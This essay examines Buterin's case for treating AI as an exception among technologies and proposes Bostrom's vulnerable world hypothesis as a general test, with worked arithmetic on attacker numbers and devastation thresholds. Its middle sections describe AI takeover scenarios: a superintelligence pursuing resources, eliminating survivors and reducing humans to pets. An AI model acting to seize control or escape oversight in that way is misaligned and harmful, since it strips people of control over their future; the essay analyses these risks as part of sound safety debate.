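# The vulnerable world hypothesis as a general test for dangerous technology, in place of an exception for AI

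## Why some technology optimists make an exception for AI

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress has, on the whole, made human life much better and will continue to do so. Some techno-optimists make an exception for artificial intelligence. They would speed up medicine, energy and most of computing, but they want special caution with AI because they think it could kill humanity or take away its control over its own future. This exception raises the question of how to treat other fields in which an invention might do catastrophic harm. With the vulnerable world hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2019, one can ask of a technology in any field whether it would, by default, devastate the civilization that invents it.

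*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) is a widely read statement of the AI exception. Its author, Vitalik Buterin, created Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain (Fortune, 2023). The essay replies to a "techno-optimist manifesto" that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a social media account devoted to AI doom had ever shared with approval.

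By 2026 the heads of AI companies were making a version of this exception. That September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to slow improvements to their models. According to Goertzel's hostile commentary, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly co-signed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously.

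### The case for technology

Buterin starts with a chart of life expectancy in several countries over the past century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward all appear as dips, but the long rise that came with better food, sanitation and medicine is much larger. He concludes that the harm from even a decade's delay is "incredibly high". He cites regulators' slowness to approve Covid tests and malaria vaccines as an example of caution that kills. He is also uneasy about slowing a single field, because fields depend on one another. His own reasoning therefore counts against any exception, and he writes that he departs from it "with a heavy heart".

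Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about which direction technology should take. His essay opens with three drawings of a person on a road. Opponents of technology see safety behind and dystopia ahead, accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead, and Buterin sees danger behind and a fork ahead. He therefore wants societies to keep developing technology, but not simply whatever is most profitable. He thinks they chose well in dealing with air pollution and the ozone layer. Newer technology fixed the problems that older technology had caused, but only because people set out to fix them, as governments did for the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol.

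Societies have repaired some of technology's harms after the fact. London, for example, cleaned its air over the decades after the Great Smog of 1952. This kind of repair requires a society that survives and has time to respond, and Buterin worries that AI might leave neither.

### What is supposed to set AI apart

Buterin writes that AI "is fundamentally different from other tech". He observes that people who dismiss the danger group AI with the printing press, the telephone, contraception and the aeroplane, all of which had opponents who turned out to be wrong. He would group it with a much smaller set of events: the origin of life, multicellular organisms overtaking single cells, humans overtaking monkeys, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. He describes AI as "a new type of mind" that may surpass human faculties. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said the question comes down to whether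 AI is the next big tool or the next species, which is a choice of reference class (the group of past cases used to predict a new one). Wiblin replied that it could plausibly be both. Buterin agreed, and said that AI had so far been a tool but the trend was toward something else.

The gravest of three more specific reasons is extinction. Buterin argues that climate change, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war might do enormous harm, but each would leave "many islands of civilization" intact to rebuild. A superintelligent AI that turned against humanity "may well leave no survivors", and might reach even a settlement on Mars. His main reason for expecting hostility is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with protection against interference. The Earth holds the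 resources, humans might interfere, and nobody knows how to make an AI care about people in a way that would hold up in unfamiliar situations. The result would be loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals against human wishes and nobody can stop it.

AI differs from pandemics and nuclear war in what could happen to the last survivors. A virus does not seek out people on remote islands, and a nuclear exchange ends when the missiles run out, but an AI that treated survivors as a threat would have a reason to pursue them. This difference is real, but it concerns how a catastrophe would end, and it depends on the AI being able to kill everyone who remained. Many forecasters doubt that it could. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer, quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risk who said the difficulty of killing nearly everyone was perhaps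 the most common argument there against extinction by AI. If the forecasters are right, AI belongs in the same category as the other catastrophes. It could still be terrible for a society that lost most of its people, even if some survived on remote islands.

Buterin himself calls the extinction story a speculative hypothesis with many steps, but he thinks it deserves some worry because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. In 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome at around 10 per cent. In the 2024 interview he lowered it to 8 or 9 per cent, partly because AI had advanced less in the past year than in the year before. Progress has since picked up again. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and says he has at most medium confidence about anything that comes next.

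Buterin's second reason concerns a future in which humanity survives. When people were asked for a future with superintelligence that they would like to live in, most pointed him to the Culture novels of Iain Banks, in which benevolent machine Minds look after comfortable humans. In his reading, the Minds make all the serious decisions and the humans are close to pets. He also does not expect a world in which humans keep giving the orders to last, because competitors who let the machines decide would pull ahead. He compares the machine to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could soon talk the child into signing a release. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, a detailed and mostly friendly response, finds this plausible but too quick. Chess is very competitive, and programs have been far stronger than people for years, yet people still run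 the world championship. The example shows that superior skill does not by itself transfer control, but it is weaker evidence about a machine whose skills include persuasion and planning.

The third reason is that AI could help human tyrants keep power. Buterin takes the old Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor far away to mean that rulers never had enough reach or attention to control everybody. Modern transport removed much of the limit on reach, and AI could remove the limit on attention, since software can watch cameras and read messages. In the interview he gave the example of Russian police who let a protest go ahead, identify the participants by facial recognition and knock on their doors days or weeks later. Robot armies would remove another check, soldiers who refuse orders, and a regime with all these tools might never fall.

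This last argument doesn't require a machine with its own goals. Cameras, drones and cheap data storage contribute to the harm, so the argument supports caution about a family of technologies that includes AI. The first two arguments do depend on a machine that outgrows human control, and some writers deny that one is coming. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent. It predicts that AI will change the economy over decades while people and organisations stay in charge. On that view, AI brings accidents, misuse and arms races but does not warrant an exception.

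### d/acc, the programme that goes with the exception

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) sets out his own programme of the same name, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" refers to an older idea from effective altruism, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Buterin wants people to build things that make defence easier relative to attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking facts, without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that without the preference for defence, a decentralized world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who never leaves. Without decentralization, the central authority itself becomes a source of danger. Without acceleration,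 people forgo the benefits of growth while whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He thinks the parts support each other, because free and democratic societies do best where defence is easy.

None of this mentions AI, and Buterin says that d/acc would make sense even if the fears about AI proved largely unfounded. His exception for AI is an addition to d/acc. In the 2025 essay, he says that if dangerous AI were perhaps five years away, he would support legal liability and, if that were too weak, an emergency brake on the world's AI hardware. His plans for biology consist of air filters, rapid tests, masks and open-source vaccines, with nothing like the brake. Yet he acknowledges in the 2023 essay that new tools make extremely deadly viruses easier to design, that a laboratory can synthesize a genetic sequence and ship it within five days, and that nobody may be able to tell who released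 the resulting virus.

### The charge of inconsistency

A critic can turn that unequal treatment into a short argument:

1. The reasons for the AI exception cite properties of AI: the harm could be extreme, nobody could reverse it, and the technology could spread beyond anyone's control.
2. Other technologies, present or future, may have the same properties.
3. A reason that rests on a property applies to everything that has it.
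4. So either the exception widens to cover those other technologies, or its defenders need a further reason that fits AI alone.

The second step is the most open to dispute, though many AI researchers seem ready to grant much of it. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) cite a statement endorsed by senior figures in the field that ranks the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Buterin's point about survivors is a reason to separate AI from those other risks. Bensinger and colleagues offer likelihood as a different reason. They hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is extinction, which hardly anyone would say of ordinary virology. But plenty of people who favour the AI exception, including Buterin, put the odds much closer to one in ten,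 so their case for it depends less on likelihood.

Another reply is that there was never a rule to make an exception to. In *The "technology" bucket error*, Elmore (2023) borrows the term "bucket error" for the mistake of lumping separate things together under one concept. The original example is a little girl who thinks that misspelling a word means she cannot be a writer. Elmore argues that "technology" is such a bucket, holding ploughs, butterfly hair clips, glucose monitors for diabetics and computer viruses, so the good record of most of them is little evidence about the next one. Enthusiasts also leave nuclear and chemical weapons out of that record, which governments have restricted without obviously holding the world back. One could equally call AI a weapon or an "alien mind", and each label would suggest a different forecast. Elmore therefore thinks it is better to ask directly how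 a more intelligent entity could hurt people, and whether it really could.

Readers who replied to *The "technology" bucket error* tried to defend the general rule. One compared it to "lying is bad", a rule of thumb worth keeping despite its exceptions because it makes people demand strong evidence before breaking it. Another answered that AI could well turn out good and still be unacceptable. If it had a 90 per cent chance of bringing abundance and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the stakes and the difficulty of changing course would be enough to override the rule. A third thought that nobody can pick a narrow reference class for a machine that does not exist yet, so the broad record of technology is the only evidence available. That reader compared AI to a bone marrow transplant that kills two in three patients but is still worth having because every patient dies without it. The analogy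 assumes its conclusion, since it is not certain that humanity will die without superintelligence.

Elmore's reply does clear the optimist of special pleading, because a person can support vaccines without supporting every invention. But someone who judges technologies one at a time, by what they can do, has accepted the third step of the argument and must now ask the same questions about engineered pathogens and whatever comes after them.

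### Earlier warnings and the urn

Others had asked those questions well before the current argument about AI. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined technological civilizations in general passing through a time of peril, in which some limit what they may do and survive while others perish. Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He feared that their products might copy themselves, and that small groups could use them without the large facilities that nuclear weapons require. His exception already extended beyond AI, and he concluded that humanity should give up some lines of research.

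Bostrom illustrates the general worry with an urn full of balls, each a possible invention or discovery. Humanity has drawn a great many, most of them white, meaning beneficial, and some in shades of grey. It has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because nobody knows how to uninvent something. The good record that techno-optimists appeal to covers only the balls drawn so far, so it cannot rule out a black one still in the urn.

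Nielsen calls technologies "recipes for ruin" if they would threaten civilization and be trivially easy to make once somebody knew how. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, Nielsen considers d/acc a good start that leaves out the hardest part, which is how to avoid learning them.

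## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says

In 1945, after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could last or was bound to destroy itself. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong count his speech as an early version of the vulnerable world hypothesis, although Russell was speaking only of nuclear war. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks the same question about technology in general. His main example is still a nuclear bomb, one that almost anyone could make.

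### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

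In this alternative history, Szilard sees at once that he must keep his discovery secret, and also that other people will soon have the same idea. He can ask the physicists most likely to find it to stop publishing, as the real Szilard did. But few will listen unless he tells them why, and then more people will know how to make the bomb. Meanwhile, physics keeps advancing until any inventive science student could work out how to make one.

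Szilard then turns to Albert Einstein, and the two write to President Roosevelt. In real history, the American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. Bostrom imagines it banning nuclear physics outside secure laboratories instead. The government could not explain the ban publicly without revealing the secret. It would have to close university physics departments, and the students and professors it forced out would try to guess the reason. Some would guess correctly and tell their colleagues, perhaps to impress them, or publish the secret in protest. Bostrom points out that when many people can each act alone, the probability that somebody will act approaches one as their number grows. If 1,000 people knew the secret and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent.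 Even if no American talked, physicists in other countries would make the discovery themselves.

The government could also try to remove the materials. It could not eliminate metal without more or less ending civilization. It could ban glass and confiscate window panes, but broken pieces would remain everywhere, and some people would hide batteries and magnets before the police arrived. Bostrom expects that the political will for such measures would probably exist only after nuclear explosions had destroyed a few cities. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would go on to destroy many more. The survivors would abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass. Informants would watch them, and the police might immediately execute anyone who had forbidden materials.

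That is the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from the ruins. The danger returns as soon as the survivors' descendants relearn to make sheet glass and electric generators.

The real world escaped this because of a fact about nature that nobody knew in 1933. Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that, at wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000. An American B83 bomb, which yields up to 1.2 megatonnes, costs even less, at about $8,000 per kilotonne. Nuclear weapons are out of most people's reach mainly because fissile material is scarce, not because the energy is expensive.

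### The hypothesis and the default condition

Informally, the hypothesis is that the urn of possible inventions contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more precise version, if people keep developing technology, they will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses "technology" broadly, so a black ball could be a machine, a scientific idea, an ideology or a way of organizing people.

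The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. One of its three features is a limited capacity for preventive policing. No state can monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. People still commit murder, for example, in states that try to prevent it. In international relations, "anarchy" usually means that no authority stands above states. Bostrom extends the idea to the people within a state, whom even a well-run government cannot perfectly control.

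Global governance is also too weak to reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, particularly when vital national security interests are involved. States cooperated to protect the ozone layer, but the nuclear powers have achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort.

The remaining feature is diversity of motives. The world has many people and states, and their motives vary as widely as one would expect of human beings. Many act largely for money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. The definition requires only that some such people exist, though their number matters a great deal when one applies the definition to a particular technology.

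All three features come in degrees, which is why Bostrom writes that civilization must "sufficiently" leave the default condition. How much change is enough depends on the danger. He uses "stabilization" to mean changing the world order enough that a particular vulnerability no longer leads to catastrophe. A vulnerability can also close without any political change, if somebody invents an affordable defence or people lose the ability to make the dangerous thing. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

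### How bad devastation has to be

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent would now be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. A 50 per cent fall in world GDP would be larger than any on record. Even the Great Depression probably shrank the world economy by no more than about 15 per cent, and most of that loss was gone a few years later.

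Bostrom sets his threshold below extinction, the one many writers on existential risk use, because he wants to know whether staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. A catastrophe could be that bad without killing everyone. People who are very suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if that were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. People who value living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

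He also describes an existential-risk version, the x-VWH, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or permanent damage to its future potential. An engineered pandemic that killed two billion people would count as devastation in the main version even if the survivors rebuilt everything. Buterin's point that a pandemic would leave islands of civilization therefore doesn't exclude pandemics from the test, although it might exclude them from the x-VWH.

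Conversely, an existential catastrophe might not meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If machines took over all the important decisions and kept humans as comfortable pets, as Buterin fears, they might permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing anyone or shrinking the economy. The main version of the hypothesis therefore covers the loss of lives and wealth better than the loss of control over the future.

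### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His example is easy nukes. Hundreds of people acting independently could each destroy a city with a homemade bomb, even though none of them could end civilization alone.

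In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. The example is "safe first strike", a variation on the Cold War. The superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, but strategists widely believe that the standoff had become more stable by the mid-1960s, because each side could retaliate after an attack. Submarines helped especially because an attacker could hardly hope to find and destroy them all at once.

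Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were very hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much larger area than in reality. Whichever side struck first would survive fairly well, or at least believe it would, and the other would be destroyed. Even if both governments preferred peace, either might attack out of fear of the other. Tracking submarines this easily has some precedent, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when his side knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Scholars disagree about how close the actual Cold War came to disaster. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk of nuclear war had always been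 very low.

Type-2b vulnerabilities involve a great many people, each of whom does slight damage. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the world might warm by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. Cheaper fossil fuels or more expensive clean energy would make the warming worse. Billions of people with ordinary reasons to burn fuel might then devastate civilization together, though none of them could do it alone. In a note, Bostrom concedes that human civilization could probably never have arisen on a planet with a climate that sensitive. He therefore suggests a less far-fetched case, in which chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer, had been useful on a far greater scale and had severe, delayed effects on the climate.

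Only someone with very unusual values would blow up a city at great cost to himself, so Type-1 vulnerabilities depend on how many people get the means to do it. Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities arise when people respond to incentives that would tempt almost anyone in their position.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the default result of discovering the technology is accidental devastation. Bostrom introduces this type with two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons. The first began in 1942, when Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realized that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed them. A 1946 report on the question still recommended more work, because the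 argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The other episode is Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954. The designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would take part in the reaction. But lithium-7 contributed even more energy, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

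Bostrom imagines a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which the atmosphere really can catch fire, the physicists overlook this as easily as physicists later overlooked lithium-7, and the 1945 test ends all life on Earth. He thinks this fits Type-0, the category for accidents, only imperfectly. Suppose the physicists had calculated a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The catastrophe would then have come partly from a race in which each side had an incentive to take the risk, which makes it a Type-2a vulnerability.

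Bostrom counts a case as truly Type-0 only if it involves bad luck and no failure of coordination. The people in charge would have proceeded even if they had all been able to agree, because they wrongly thought the benefits outweighed the costs. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analysed the possibility consider the risk completely negligible. Bostrom replies that their analysis might contain a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculation did, and that such a flaw is far more likely than an extraordinary stroke of bad luck. He admits that even this example is not perfectly clean, since countries may fund such experiments partly to compete for prestige.

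### What kind of claim it is

Under the hypothesis, devastation becomes extremely likely only if technological development continues and the world remains in the semi-anarchic default condition. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still expect humanity to survive, because they expect the world order to change in time. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He describes his paper's main contribution as a set of concepts for thinking about the problem.

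Nielsen approves of this, since a question can be valuable before anybody knows the answer, and proposes a "very rough" converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen deliberately avoids simply negating Bostrom's claim. If future technology gave civilization a 40 per cent chance of devastation, Bostrom's hypothesis would be false, because 40 per cent is not "extremely likely", but few people would call such a world friendly. There is a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses. Both hypotheses can even be true, because Nielsen's concerns the end of civilization and Bostrom's has a lower threshold. A technology that reliably killed a third of humanity, and never more, would make the world vulnerable in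 Bostrom's sense but could leave it friendly in Nielsen's.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. It concerns all possible future technologies, so no number of harmless inventions can refute it. Someone could refute the Friendly World Hypothesis by inventing a cheap device that killed everyone, but even that would not prove the disaster had been nearly inevitable, and nobody would survive to record the result. The danger of a technology also depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity.

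People can find the hypothesis more or less plausible, but Nielsen draws on the history of science to argue that they should take it seriously. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in protective magnesium oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could ignite the sand. The fire would keep spreading because magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example illustrates how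 a world could be vulnerable for a very long time without any sign of it.

One objection is that if such an easy catastrophe were possible on Earth, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen answers that very few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, but a scientist who understands the subject can search for a dangerous one on purpose. This weakens the objection but gives no positive reason to think a dangerous arrangement exists.

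Bostrom's urn makes prediction seem hopeless, because the colour of every ball comes as a surprise. He suggests a more realistic urn in which the balls also differ in texture, and the texture gives a clue to the colour before anyone draws the ball. The astronomer Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in a "tech tree" to locate the dangerous ones in advance. Without clues of this kind, people could apply a general test for dangerous technology only to things they had already invented.

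*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) argues that civilization could also collapse without any single black ball. Useful technologies come to depend on one another, as a modern farm depends on satellites, chip factories and remote servers. If a system needs all of its parts, and they fail independently with probabilities F₁ to Fₙ, the chance that it fails is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ). With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, this is about 63 per cent. Manheim hypothesizes that such fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. This competes with Bostrom's urn picture, but Manheim offers it as an addition to Bostrom's hypothesis, a fifth kind of vulnerability that preventive policing would not reduce. It assumes that efficiency will keep taking priority over resilience in at least one critical system, which Manheim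 grants could turn out to be false.

### How vulnerable, and is it getting worse?

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the machines escape control. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, suggested asking how vulnerable the world is instead of whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could do enormous damage but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a large share of the world's resources. In 2026, according to Nielsen, bioengineering has made world-changing destruction plausibly available to smaller actors at much lower cost.

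This version is easier to use, because people can compare one year with another and credit institutions that reduce the danger. It is also less precise, because Bostrom states how much harm counts and how likely it must be, while Nielsen gives no scale for measuring vulnerability. One possible scale is the probability of devastation within the next ten years if policing and global governance stay as they are.

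Nielsen's comparison of 1900, 1960 and 2026 also implies a trend that others have questioned. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson noted that many people in technology believed small groups and individuals were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. Hanson was sceptical and had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He also quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, had compared weapons by a theoretical index of lethality. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons scored about equally per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed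 large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. One of Hanson's readers objected that the price of developing a weapon would not stop someone from stealing it.

Hanson's doubt counts against the idea that the world had been growing steadily more vulnerable to individuals up to 2018, but much less against Bostrom's hypothesis, which allows for a sudden jump in vulnerability. Nobody could have used a record of the damage done by lone attackers before 1933 to predict a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, and the inhabitants of the magnesium planet would have had no earlier fires to learn from.

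Hanson also worried about reasoning from such extreme scenarios, citing the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law". Unlikely scenarios can be found to support either more government or less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He thought that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger governance should also look for new dangers in it. Bostrom had said almost nothing about its disadvantages because he considered them already well known.

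## How easy destruction must be before a technology counts as a black ball

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. Bostrom does not put numbers on either, but he points out that one can make up for the other. The more people a single attack would kill, the harder the attack can be before the technology stops qualifying. A simple multiplication makes the trade-off more definite:

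expected successful attacks = people able × fraction willing × chance of success

Multiplying the result by the deaths per attack gives the expected deaths, which can be compared with Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.2 billion deaths.

The fraction of people willing to use a weapon matters as much as the weapon itself. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) gives readers a choice between two imaginary worlds. In the first, almost every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In the second, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. The expected number of attacks in the first world would be zero if nobody there wanted to attack anyone, even though the second world looks safer.

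### Many attackers who each do limited harm

Suppose a new technology lets anybody on Earth kill a million people, and one person in a million is willing to do so. Bostrom finds it plausible that the share of people whom no punishment would deter is even higher. In a world of 8 billion people, that makes 8,000 attackers. Killing 1.2 billion people would take 1,200 successful attacks, so the technology would reach the threshold for devastation even if the police stopped 85 per cent of the attackers.

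If a less destructive weapon killed 100,000 people per attack, all 8,000 attackers could succeed and 800 million people would die, or 10 per cent of humanity. This would be the worst disaster in history, but it would not meet the death threshold in Bostrom's definition.

Bostrom's own example of easy nukes is closer to the threshold for a black ball than it first appears. The example involves hundreds of bombers, and if there were 300, each would have to kill four million people on average to reach 1.2 billion deaths. But his definition also covers a deep and lasting economic collapse, which the loss of 300 large cities might well cause. Famines and wars would probably follow too, adding to the direct deaths.

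### One attack that is enough

Now suppose that a single successful attack would devastate civilization, that 30,000 people are able to attack, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. If every attempt succeeds, the expected number of attacks is 0.03 a year, or 1.5 over 50 years. The chance of getting through all 50 years without an attack is 0.999999¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 78 per cent. If only 300 people are able to attack, the chance of catastrophe over the same period is about 1.5 per cent.

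*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the same mathematics to the question of why astronomers have found no other civilizations. If E people (or states) can each end civilization, and each does so with probability P in a given year, the chance of surviving for y years is (1 − P)ᴱʸ. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If P is one in a million, the median is about 23 years when 30,000 people have that ability and about 2,300 years when 300 do.

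Bostrom's definition has no time limit. This is a problem because, if nothing ever changed, somebody would almost certainly use even the technology that only 300 people could master, given enough thousands of years. A sensible limit is the time people would need to develop a defence, since a good enough defence would close the vulnerability. Sotos proposes comparing that time with how long the risk would take to reach 1 per cent. If 30,000 people could master the technology, the risk would reach 1 per cent in about four months.

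The number of people able to use a technology will probably also change. If it started at 300 and grew continuously at 10 per cent a year, it would pass 40,000 within 50 years. The chance of catastrophe over that period would be about 36 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent if the number stayed at 300. A technology can begin as a modest risk and become a black ball as knowledge and equipment spread, even if nobody invents anything new.

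The choice of threshold can matter even more. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013), in which each of 10 billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of releasing something that kills about half of humanity. Cooper found that such a civilization would last 8,000 years on average, but he counted it as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people were left. Attacks would begin at a rate of 1,000 a year, and the first would far exceed Bostrom's threshold.

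### Moderately easy nukes and moderately easy bio-doom

Bostrom compares two imaginary inventions that would each take a team of five semi-skilled people a year to use. In "moderately easy nukes", the team makes one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", it makes a biological agent that would kill billions after being released at a single point. He thinks the bomb might not quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability, but the biological agent would.

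The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that each bomb kills 50,000 people and that all 8,000 willing people find one another and form 1,600 teams of five. If every team succeeds, they kill 80 million people in a year, or 1 per cent of humanity. They would have to keep this up for 15 years, with nobody stopping them, to reach the 15 per cent threshold. In the biological case, only one team has to succeed, and only once. Even if each of the 1,600 teams had only a 1 in 500 chance, there would be about a 96 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

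A success rate among attackers that would be tolerable for the bomb is therefore far too high for the biological agent. A government that stopped 99 per cent of the bomb-makers would have done very well, but if it stopped 99 per cent of 1,600 teams with the biological agent, 16 would remain.

### Why halving the residual might barely help

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction would reduce the danger much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

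His reason is that nobody knows in advance how destructive a black ball would be. Suppose somebody invents a technology with which an average person could easily kill at least a million people. Bostrom suggests that it may be roughly as likely to let that person kill one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers it would take to devastate civilization varies just as widely:

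| Deaths per attack | Successful attacks needed to kill 1.2 billion people |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

Suppose a campaign against extremism reduces the number of attackers from 1,000 to 500. This saves civilization only if destroying it with the technology requires between 501 and 1,000 attackers. If it requires fewer, the remaining 500 are enough. Suppose also that the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance. That range spans three orders of magnitude, and halving the number of attackers covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of one order, so the campaign removes about 0.30/3, or 10 per cent, of the risk. If the range spans six orders of magnitude and the number of attackers starts at the top of it, halving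 that number removes about 0.30/6, or 5 per cent.

The result depends on the initial number of attackers. If all 8,000 people in the earlier illustration could attack successfully, cutting their number to 4,000 would not change the result in any row of the table, because no row requires more than 1,200 attackers.

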